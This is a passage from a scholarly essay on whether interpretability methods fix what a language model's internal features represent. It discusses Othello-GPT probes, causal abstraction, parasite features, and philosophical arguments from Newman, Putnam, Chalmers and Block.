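In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors without the edit to 0.06 with it. This result is more impressive because the network cannot have produced the right answers for an unreachable board by repeating what usually follows a similar list of moves.

Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. Another network, which they had trained on championship games, also represented the board, but many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned from people trying to win.

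### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's).

| Probe | Classes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
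| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Because the players alternate, a direction that represents "mine" picks out black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. A linear probe for colour uses the same weights on every turn, so it can't adjust for this change, but a non-linear probe can combine the direction with information about whose turn it is.

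With the right directions, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board much more simply, by adding a fixed direction, scaled to a suitable size, to the activity at each layer, without any repeated calculation. When they changed the owner of a disc, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by pushing the activity towards "empty", it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.73. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that later researchers found linear representations of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

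The evidence for "mine" over "black" comes from how the network uses the activity. The same direction has the same effect on its predictions whichever colour is about to move. Also, some of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, take information from only one player's moves and switch players each turn. Information alone would not have favoured "mine", because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description of the board into the other, and probes recovered both.

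But several descriptions still fit. The network doesn't play for either side, so "mine" has to be understood relative to the current player. It could mean "belonging to the current player", or it could mean "able to close a trap", since the current player can use those discs to trap others. These descriptions apply to the same discs in every game, and editing the activity would have the same effect under all of them.

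Nanda and colleagues found a similar case with "empty". They compared its direction with the signal the network's first layer sends when someone has played on a square. The average cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions, was −0.862. The direction for "empty" therefore amounts to "nobody has played here". In Othello, a played square never becomes empty again, so on the 60 squares where players can move, the two labels are always true or false together.

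A successful edit shows that the represented board can control the network's predictions, but not that the network would have depended on it without the edit. From about the thirtieth move of the game, the network often computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares remain. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the represented board in 1,000 late positions, the predictions still followed the edit, with an average of 0.112 errors. They suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves.

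Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT meets all four of his conditions. It also comes close to meeting Harding's three. After an edit, the network's activity is wrong about the actual game, and the network chooses moves that would be legal if that activity were right. To find a misrepresentation that arises without editing, one could take the rare games in which the network picks an illegal move, correct the represented board, and see whether the choice improves.

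Othello is an unusually favourable case because the researchers always knew the state of the board and which moves it allowed. A successful edit therefore had to make the model predict a particular set of moves. The Golden Gate Bridge has no such set of consequences, so a researcher who alters a feature for the bridge has to judge whether the resulting text is about the right thing.

### When causes and effects suggest different labels

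A label based on what activates a feature can fail to predict what the feature does. For example, one feature helped Claude 3.5 Haiku find the last digit of 36 + 59. Someone who looked only at its inputs would label it "numbers ending in 6 and 9", while someone who looked only at its effects would label it "answers ending in 5". Both labels are correct, because the feature is part of the calculation that gets from those numbers to that answer.

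Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that describing a feature requires describing both what activates it and how it affects the model's output. They test separately whether a description predicts which texts activate the feature and whether it predicts how the output changes when the feature is strengthened. They also propose two ways of writing descriptions from a feature's effects. One finds the words in the model's vocabulary that the feature's direction most directly promotes, and the other strengthens the feature and records which words become more likely. These descriptions were especially useful for steering, and they improved existing methods based on activating texts. However, they can only describe effects that show up in particular words, and the test of effects was fairly noisy.

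Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features separate scores for how well they captured patterns in the input and how clearly they affected the output. Few features scored highly on both. When the researchers discarded features with weak effects on the output, steering worked two to three times better.

Philosophers disagree about what should determine a representation's content. Harding notes that some theories emphasise the process that produces the representation and others the processes that respond to it. In the frog's case, small dark moving things produce the internal state, and the behaviour that responds to it gets the frog fed. Specifying the state's content any further requires other facts, such as what the frog's ancestors evolved to do. The safest label for a network's feature gives both its usual causes and its usual effects, although that leaves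 open which of them the feature represents.

Effects can also disagree among themselves. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied how three language models represent relations between words. They trained a probe to recognise the relation between two words, found the autoencoder features that contributed most to its decision, and then removed those features or added them to sentences about unrelated words. For each relation they calculated

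margin = score for the relation − highest score for any of the other three relations

and compared the margin before and after the change. The effects were strong only in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models.

| Relation | Example | Rise in the share of unrelated pairs that the probe assigned to the relation, after adding features | Share of all pairs with the relation that the probe stopped recognising, after removing features |
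|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | happy, joyful | 66 points | 24% |
| Antonymy | happy, sad | 79 points | 62% |
| Hypernymy | dog, animal | 69 points | 35% |
| Hyponymy | dog, beagle | 75 points | 41% |

A hypernym is a more general term and a hyponym a more specific one. Adding features raised the margin about equally for both, by 3.07 and 2.97 in standardised units. Removing them lowered it by only 0.18 for hypernymy, compared with 0.94 for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model represents hypernymy redundantly, so enough of the signal remains after the main features are removed. Measured by the share of pairs in the table, however, synonymy was even harder to suppress than hypernymy.

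These results show that a feature can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary for it, but they don't show how Llama uses the features. Diera and Scherp measured effects on the probe rather than on the words the model produces, and they say they make no claim about its output. They also chose features that strongly influenced the probe, so some effect was almost guaranteed. Removing randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect, which confirms that the choice mattered. But a probe's response is still evidence about what information the features carry, not about whether the model uses it in Harding's sense.

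### Effects that come from a dormant pathway

Even a large effect on a model's output can mislead. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that patching can combine a direction that doesn't affect the output with a dormant one, which normally never varies between inputs.

A network with three units is enough to show the problem. The input x is either 1 or −1. Unit A always equals x, unit B always equals 0, unit C always equals x, and the output is 2B + C. The activity is therefore (1, 0, 1) when x is 1 and (−1, 0, −1) when x is −1, and the output always equals x. The output's value comes entirely from unit C. Unit A carries the same information as C but has no effect on the output.

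Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction weighting A and B equally represents x. The direction carries the information, because A + B always equals x. To test whether the network uses it, she runs the network with x = 1 and patches in the direction's value from the run with x = −1. A + B has to fall from 1 to −1, and since the direction weights the two units equally, each falls by 1. The activity becomes (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

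The patch changed the output to exactly what it would be for the other input, even though C, which the network really uses, stayed the same. The direction seems to pass the tests for both information and use because A supplied all the information and B, which never changes when the network runs normally, produced all the effect.

Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their patches. The first objection seems right, since a direction the model normally uses to compute its output may also have a part that later layers ignore. Finding such a part is therefore not enough to dismiss a result. In the three-unit network, the better reason to dismiss the result is that the patch gave B a value that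 no input would produce.

### Activity outside the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, treat this as one case of a more general problem. An intervention can create a combination of activity that never occurs naturally, even when each part of it does. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common kinds of intervention produced unnatural activity in practice.

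They illustrate the danger with a circuit that receives four numbers and has to distinguish two classes, A and B. It has three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit's answer is A if the three outputs add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural states. A common way to push activity from one class to the other is to add the difference between their averages, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

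| State | Activity | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Class A, second state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Class B, first state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Class B, second state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Class B, first state, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Class B, second state, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

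The intervention works both times, but for the first state it works only through u₃, which no natural state activates. A researcher who saw only the answers would think she had found how the circuit recognises class A. Activating u₃ may also have effects in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, it makes no difference in most contexts, but it can combine with a contextual signal that is normally too weak to matter and switch the answer to a third class. Researchers would have to test every context to rule out such effects.

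Unnatural activity is not always harmful. Later layers may ignore the unnatural part, or may respond only to whether a number is positive or negative. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. Using a dormant unit doesn't undermine the claim that adding a certain direction makes the model answer A, but it might undermine the claim that the model ordinarily reaches A through that direction.

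The Golden Gate Bridge experiment pushed the feature far above its natural values, so the result supports the modest claim better than the ambitious one. The Othello edits also went outside the natural range, deliberately in the case of the impossible boards. But a dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation for the Othello results, because it would have had to produce the right set of legal moves for a thousand different boards.

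As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose keeping altered activity close to natural activity. They worked with a method that learns which directions in a network correspond to the variables of a proposed algorithm. During this learning they added a penalty,

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

where ĥ is the altered activity and h* is the average of natural activity from inputs for which the variables have the intended values. The penalty is smallest when the two are close together and point the same way. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the altered activity more natural without making the interventions less accurate. In an artificial task, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between altered and natural activity from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions it found also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

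Grant and colleagues describe this as a first step. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful differences, they have no general way to tell the two apart, and small differences can still activate a dormant pathway. A penalty that pulled activity towards an average of natural states could also pull it towards the wrong answer, because that average need not be a natural state itself. In their own circuit, the average of the two natural states in class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output 0 for this average, so the circuit would assign it to class B.

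## Whether the whole causal structure selects one interpretation

Experiments on one feature at a time often produce results that fit several labels. For example, every edit to Othello-GPT's internal board fits both "belonging to the current player" and "able to close a trap". But a network's features also affect one another, and perhaps only one set of labels fits all of those relations at once. Researchers test this by comparing a network with an algorithm whose variables already have meanings.

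### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, because we can read its weights and calculate its activations, but we lack a simpler description that is true of the network and that people can understand. Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm provides such a description. The theory requires interventions on the algorithm to have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

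A common test case is a task with four inputs:

y = ((a = b) = (c = d))

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. One algorithm for the task computes whether a equals b (p) and whether c equals d (q), then answers true if p and q have the same value.

Suppose the inputs are 3, 3, 5 and 8. Then p is true, q is false, and the answer is false. To intervene on p, a researcher replaces its value with the one from a second run, on the inputs 2, 7, 4 and 4, where p is false. Both p and q are then false, so the answer changes to true. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The run they alter is the base, and the run that supplies the new value is the source.

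Making the same swap in a network is harder, because nobody knows in advance which part of the activity corresponds to p. An alignment map, φ, is a proposal about this. It translates the list of activations at a layer into a new list of the same length, in a way that can be undone. The researcher assigns some entries of the new list to p and others to q, and leaves the rest unassigned. A swap then has five steps:

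1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activity at the chosen layer.
2. Use φ to translate both lists.
3. Replace the base's entries for p with the source's.
4. Translate the altered list back into ordinary activity.
5. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed:

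accuracy = swaps after which the two answers agree ÷ all swaps tried

Researchers usually find φ by training. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust φ until the answers agree as often as possible. Grant and colleagues used this method when they added their penalty for unnatural activity.

### Equal or different

Suppose a network scores 100 per cent with an algorithm that has one component for each of two pairs of inputs. Each component is in state 1 or state 0, and the last step outputs true if the two states match. A researcher could read 1 as "equal" and 0 as "different", or the other way round.

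| States of the two components | If 1 means "equal" | If 1 means "different" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | equal, equal | different, different | true |
| 1, 0 | equal, different | different, equal | false |
| 0, 1 | different, equal | equal, different | false |
| 0, 0 | different, different | equal, equal | true |

On both readings, the network answers true exactly when the two pairs get the same description, so the last step is correct in every row. Swaps don't distinguish the readings either. If the researcher changes the states from 1, 0 to 0, 0, the output changes from false to true, as it should on both readings.

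The last step rules out mixed readings. If 1 meant "equal" in one component and "different" in the other, the network would wrongly answer true when only one pair matched. So 1 must mean the same thing in both components, but nothing downstream determines whether that is "equal" or "different".

The link to the inputs does determine what the first component's states mean. The component is in state 1 when a equals b. If that state meant "different", the component would be wrong on every input, and the network would reach the right answer only because a second error always cancelled the first. Anyone who prefers that reading has to explain why a state's causes should have no bearing on what it means.

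Even the full causal structure, from inputs to output, does not fix what the inputs represent. In the experiments on this task, each input is a list of four numbers, and no fact about the network determines whether those numbers describe colours, faces or nothing at all. The structure can show at most that a component represents whether two inputs are the same.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

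The example assumed that the researcher had already found the right components. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital images can.
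- No two inputs produce the same activity at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some activity that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem covers every such algorithm, so a perfect match is no evidence for one over another. The other assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce nearly every possible output in practice.

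In the proof, the map itself does the algorithm's computation. Since every input produces different activity, the map can give each input its own code and write a version of that code into every entry of the translated list. The entry for p then identifies the whole input, including whether a equals b. When a researcher replaces that entry with the one from the source input, the list contains the source's code in one place and the base's code everywhere else. No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so the map can be defined to translate it back into whatever activity makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

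The map therefore resembles Block's conversation machine, in that it stores an answer for every combination of base and source. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not whether anyone could find one by training on a limited number of examples.

Their experiments show that researchers can often find one. In the equality task, they trained small networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which got more than 99 per cent of answers right. They then compared three kinds of alignment map: one that used the neurons as they were, a linear one and a flexible non-linear one. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm above fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that p and q are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, which removed the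 evidence for that difference. Non-linear maps even reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

For one algorithm, which copies the first input, a, into its middle variable and works out everything else in the last step, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. By the theorem, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, at least for any finite set of inputs on which the assumptions hold. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it got more than 99 per cent of them right, but with 1.28 million examples it never passed 55 per cent. They concluded that the map was too small to store what the proof requires.

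They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as one about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's middle variable records which of the two people is the giver, and the algorithm answers with the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet a non-linear map matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. After training, they could also match the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smaller models, which still could not do the task.

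These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. An untrained model cannot work out who received the mango, so the map must have supplied that ability.

### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

Philosophers found similar problems long before anyone trained an alignment map. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that science tells us about the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic nature. We know the pattern of relations between events, but not what those relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Any three people fit the pattern "first, second, third" under some relation, even if it is only the order in which someone happened to list them. Saying that some relation or other has a given pattern therefore tells us only how many things there are.

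The theorem about alignment maps depends on the number of states in much the same way. Its assumptions guarantee that each layer has enough distinct states, and enough ways of reaching each answer, for the map to arrange them as the algorithm requires. If any arrangement is allowed, we learn little about a network beyond its answers from the fact that some map connects it to an algorithm.

Hilary Putnam applied this kind of argument to computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. For example, an automaton with no inputs might alternate between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, because its surroundings keep affecting it. Over four minutes, we can therefore call the rock's states in the first and third minutes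 "A" and its states in the second and fourth "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does. For systems with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded that anything with the right behaviour also has every internal organisation that would produce that behaviour. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is close to a version of this conclusion for neural networks.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A real implementation must also support counterfactuals, so that if the system had started in B, it would have gone to A next. Nothing about the rock guarantees this. Chalmers saw that this requirement was not enough, because an object containing a clock and a dial could still implement every automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore added that when a machine's state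 has several parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the object.

Causal abstraction includes the requirement about counterfactuals, since every swap tests what the network would do if a variable had a different value. The theorem still holds because the alignment map also determines which physical change counts as changing the variable. The maps in the proof don't meet Chalmers's requirement about separate parts, because each entry in the translated list can depend on every neuron in the layer. Interpretability researchers had good reason to give up that requirement, since networks often seem to spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts.

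### Many explanations of one small network

Restoring the requirement would still leave more than one interpretation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search the possible explanations almost exhaustively.

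Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. In one, the researcher looks for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then works out what its neurons compute. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. These had an average of 535.8 interpretations each in which every neuron behaved as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, for a total of 45,543.

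In the other strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that match its variables. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, while another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

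These totals leave out the ambiguity between "equal" and "different", because the researchers treated interpretations that differed only in swapping 0 and 1 as trivial duplicates. To avoid counting these, they assigned 1 to the larger range of activity by convention.

Some of the explanations don't conflict, because circuits that each work on their own may be copies of the same mechanism. Deleting the rest of the network also shows only that a circuit can perform the task alone, not that the intact network relies on it. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because researchers use the same test to decide which algorithm a network runs.

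When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though the reduction levelled off after four gates. A model that uses the same neurons for many tasks may therefore have fewer possible interpretations, but large models also have far more neurons.

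One response is that we don't need a unique explanation if several predict the network's behaviour and let us control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. This response works for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a component represents "at least one input is true" or "only the first input is true", because those are true in different circumstances.

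Even if we agreed on which algorithm a network implements, we could still be uncertain which parts of the network represent the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one alignment map can connect the same network to the same algorithm.

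### Linear maps

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear alignment maps. The simplest kind rotates the activity and then swaps the amount along one direction. If h is the base's activity, s is the source's and d is a direction of length 1, the altered activity is

h′ = h + (d·s − d·h)d

The swap changes only the base's activity along d. A map of this kind can't store an answer for every combination of inputs, or translate a mixture into whatever activity would give the right answer. For the swap to work, the activity along d must already differ between the relevant inputs, and the later layers must already respond to it.

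This explains why linear maps did not fit everything. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did, and approached 100 per cent only after full training. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. As training went on, non-linear maps with only one or two layers also became perfect.

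Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the trained model represents the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Limiting researchers to linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly, which is an open question. There is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so a linear map could miss them. But if researchers allow maps of any complexity, every algorithm fits the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be.

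Later work showed that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an imaginary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records the subject's gender but has no effect. An alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that gender appears to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

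A version with two numbers shows how. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n control the verb, which is "are" if n is above 0 and "is" if n is below 0. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. The activity (g, n) is therefore (−1, −1) for a man and (1, −1) for a woman. A researcher uses the linear map

u = g, w = n − g

and takes u to be the variable. To translate back, she sets g = u and n = u + w. For the man, u is −1 and w is 0. When she replaces his u with the woman's, which is 1, n becomes 1 + 0 = 1, and the model writes "are". For the woman, w is −2. When she replaces the woman's u with the man's, n becomes −1 − 2 = −3, and the model writes "is". Both results fit the absurd rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, although gender has no effect on the verb in this network.

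Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It resembles the earlier case of a dormant pathway, except that the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs widely enough and another steers the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The absurd rule also worked on a real model, Pythia-1b. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, swapping the supposed gender variable strongly affected the verb in sentences not used to train the map. This interpretation is not credible, because the unaltered model doesn't write "the woman are".

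Their other example is more worrying because the interpretation is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, and it might have a variable for whether to carry a 1. If it does, then since 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, putting the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map yielded one that produced the expected changes.

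Further tests suggested that the model doesn't use the carry variable. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map relied on, the model's accuracy on sums fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this is not conclusive. When the researchers moved the activity around within the two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. For a variable that the model does use, the number of a verb's subject, the researchers could line up the two directions. They could also link the carry direction to changes in the answer other than 10, which makes no sense if the model uses it for carrying. These findings fit the earlier evidence that language models add without carrying.

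Linear maps therefore exclude the most extreme cases in the original theorem, but a high score with a linear map is not enough to show that a network uses the variable. Researchers also need to check what happens when they remove the variable, and whether the difference between inputs itself changes the output.

### Testing on new inputs

A map that only stores answers should fail on inputs it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the sentences about giving. In their main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When they used one set of names to train the map and another to test it, even a complex map could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model. For the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, a non-linear map still matched the algorithm perfectly, and a linear one did reasonably well.

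This is the best evidence that a non-linear match can reflect something a model has learned. It also shows that it is easy to choose too weak a test, because the map for the untrained model had scored 100 per cent on new sentences with familiar names. In the equality task, the untrained networks still scored more than 80 per cent when the researchers tested with fresh numbers. New inputs are useful only if a map that had memorised the training inputs would fail on them.

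Testing on new inputs also can't rule out an interpretation that fits every input equally well. Parasite features worked on inputs held back for testing. The reversed reading of "equal" and "different" gives the right output for any numbers, so no test of outputs alone can count against it.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues recommend applying this idea to interpretability. A researcher would state which interpretations she cannot tell apart with her evidence, and which further evidence or assumptions would narrow them down. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised, so it takes a magnet to tell them apart.

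An autoencoder might rebuild a model's activity from two numbers, one for speech and one for music. We could replace each number with a different mixture of the two and change the decoder to undo the mixing. The rebuilt activity would be the same, so we cannot use accuracy to decide which version describes the model. Preferring sparse activity narrows the choice, but different sparse solutions can score about equally well.

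Causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the causal variables behind data, has found conditions that leave only one solution. Joshi and colleagues developed a method that uses pairs of texts differing in an unknown number of concepts. If the concepts vary in enough different ways across the pairs, the method provably recovers each one separately. But if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method cannot separate the two, however many pairs there are. A researcher who knows this can collect the missing kinds of data, such as texts on the same topic with different sentiments.

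Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee doesn't fix the order or scale of the concepts the method returns. A change of scale can include multiplying by −1, which would turn a variable for "equal" into one for "different". A researcher still has to read the inputs to decide which variable is sentiment and which end of it is positive. The proofs also assume that there are underlying concepts to recover. Joshi and colleagues accept that interpretability researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to check against, so they prefer to ask what can be learned from a given set of interactions with the model.

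Different uses need different degrees of precision. Steering a model towards politeness may only require knowing which group of dimensions is involved, but editing a single fact may require separating the individual variables. A label such as "deception" must at least be precise enough to rule out readings under which the model would be doing something harmless.

### Reading labels from the connections

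Newman's objection assumes that we are free to choose any relation with the right pattern. If we fix the relation in advance, the pattern may fit in only one way. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tested whether one such relation, the similarity between neurons' incoming weights, reveals what the neurons represent.

He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit from 0 to 9. He trained some normally and others with dropout, which switched off a random 20 per cent of the hidden neurons at each training step. For each network, he made a ten-by-ten table showing how similar each output neuron's incoming weights were to every other's. He then shuffled the neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for.

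To do so, Lässig averaged the tables from five networks whose labels he knew. He then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the shuffled neurons and chose the one that brought the new table closest to the average. This method correctly identified every neuron in networks trained with dropout, 38 per cent in networks with ordinary training, and 12 per cent in untrained networks. Guessing would identify 10 per cent. The two kinds of trained network were almost equally good at recognising digits, so networks that perform a task about equally well can differ greatly in how much their connections reveal.

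The method works because some pairs of digits are more alike than others. A 4 may resemble a 9 more than a 0, for example, so exchanging two labels makes the table fit less well. Lässig's results improved steadily as he used more of the ten neurons. With only two, he did no better than chance, because the similarity between them is the same in either order. Both readings of the equality network remain possible for a similar reason, since exchanging "equal" and "different" leaves the last step unchanged.

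Lässig argues that the result supports the idea that a network's internal relations can fix what its states represent. He says his method discovers structure already in the network, unlike a file format, which is a convention someone imposes on a string of bits. The matching also worked well between networks with different numbers of layers and neurons, which supports this claim. For networks trained with dropout, a separate classifier identified from the connections whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothes, and was right 99.8 per cent of the time.

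However, the names of the digits came from the five labelled networks. The table alone shows that a neuron has the same position among its neighbours as the neuron that people call "7" in other networks. Ten invented symbols that resembled one another to the same degrees could produce the same table, and it would not show whether the neuron stood for one of them or for a 7. Lässig acknowledges that he measured ambiguity given a known context, including the type of network and the data. He suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might infer the context from structure too. But that decoder would also learn from networks that someone had labelled.

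The lower score also doesn't mean that ordinary training leaves a neuron's content indeterminate. Lässig compared only the weights leading into the last layer, and other connections might have identified more of the neurons. Anyone who can show the network handwritten 7s can also see which output neuron responds to them.

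## Whether a feature keeps the same role in every context

Lässig identified output neurons by their relations to one another. Conceptual-role semantics, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended, extends this idea to meaning in general. It holds that a state has its content because of its place in a network of inferences. If this theory is right, a feature that plays different roles on different prompts may have no single content for a label to name.

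### Meaning as a place in a network

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, presents the theory as a version of functionalism, which explains mental states by their causal roles. The theory is easiest to understand with a logical word. Suppose a thinker uses a symbol, #, and is disposed to infer A from "A # B", to infer B from "A # B", and to infer "A # B" from A and B together. Her symbol plays the role of "and". If she inferred "A # B" from A alone, it would be closer to "or". A word like "dog" has a much larger role, which includes the sights and sounds that lead someone to think a dog is present, the conclusions she draws from this, and what she then does.

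Block's examples show why psychologists might want such a theory. If he believes "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump aside. If he believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may stay where he is, because he might think he is Napoleon. Both beliefs are about the same man, but they have different effects. Block uses the term "narrow meaning" for the aspect of meaning that explains this difference. He distinguishes it from wide meaning, which also depends on which people and things outside the head a thought is about.

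He also points out that meaning is relative to a system. The ink marks that teachers in Edinburgh read as an A might count as an H in Chicago. The question here is whether a feature's meaning can similarly change from one prompt to the next inside one model.

### The threat of holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that conceptual-role semantics leads to holism, the view that every part of a state's role helps determine its content. Suppose Fred believes that brown cows are dangerous. His disposition to infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" is then part of the role "brown cow" has for him. If he changes his mind, the role changes and so does the meaning, which means the claim he now rejects is not the one he used to accept. By the same reasoning, two people who seem to disagree about whether brown cows are dangerous mean different things by "brown cow", so they aren't really disagreeing.

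On a holist view, every round of further training would give every feature in a neural network a new content, because training changes the weights that connect the features. Labels that were true of the features before training would then be false. Even a small edit would have this effect. For example, a researcher can edit a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the model may give the new answer to some prompts but not others. A holist would have to say that the model's state for the tower has a new meaning, and could not describe the edit as changing a belief about the same tower.

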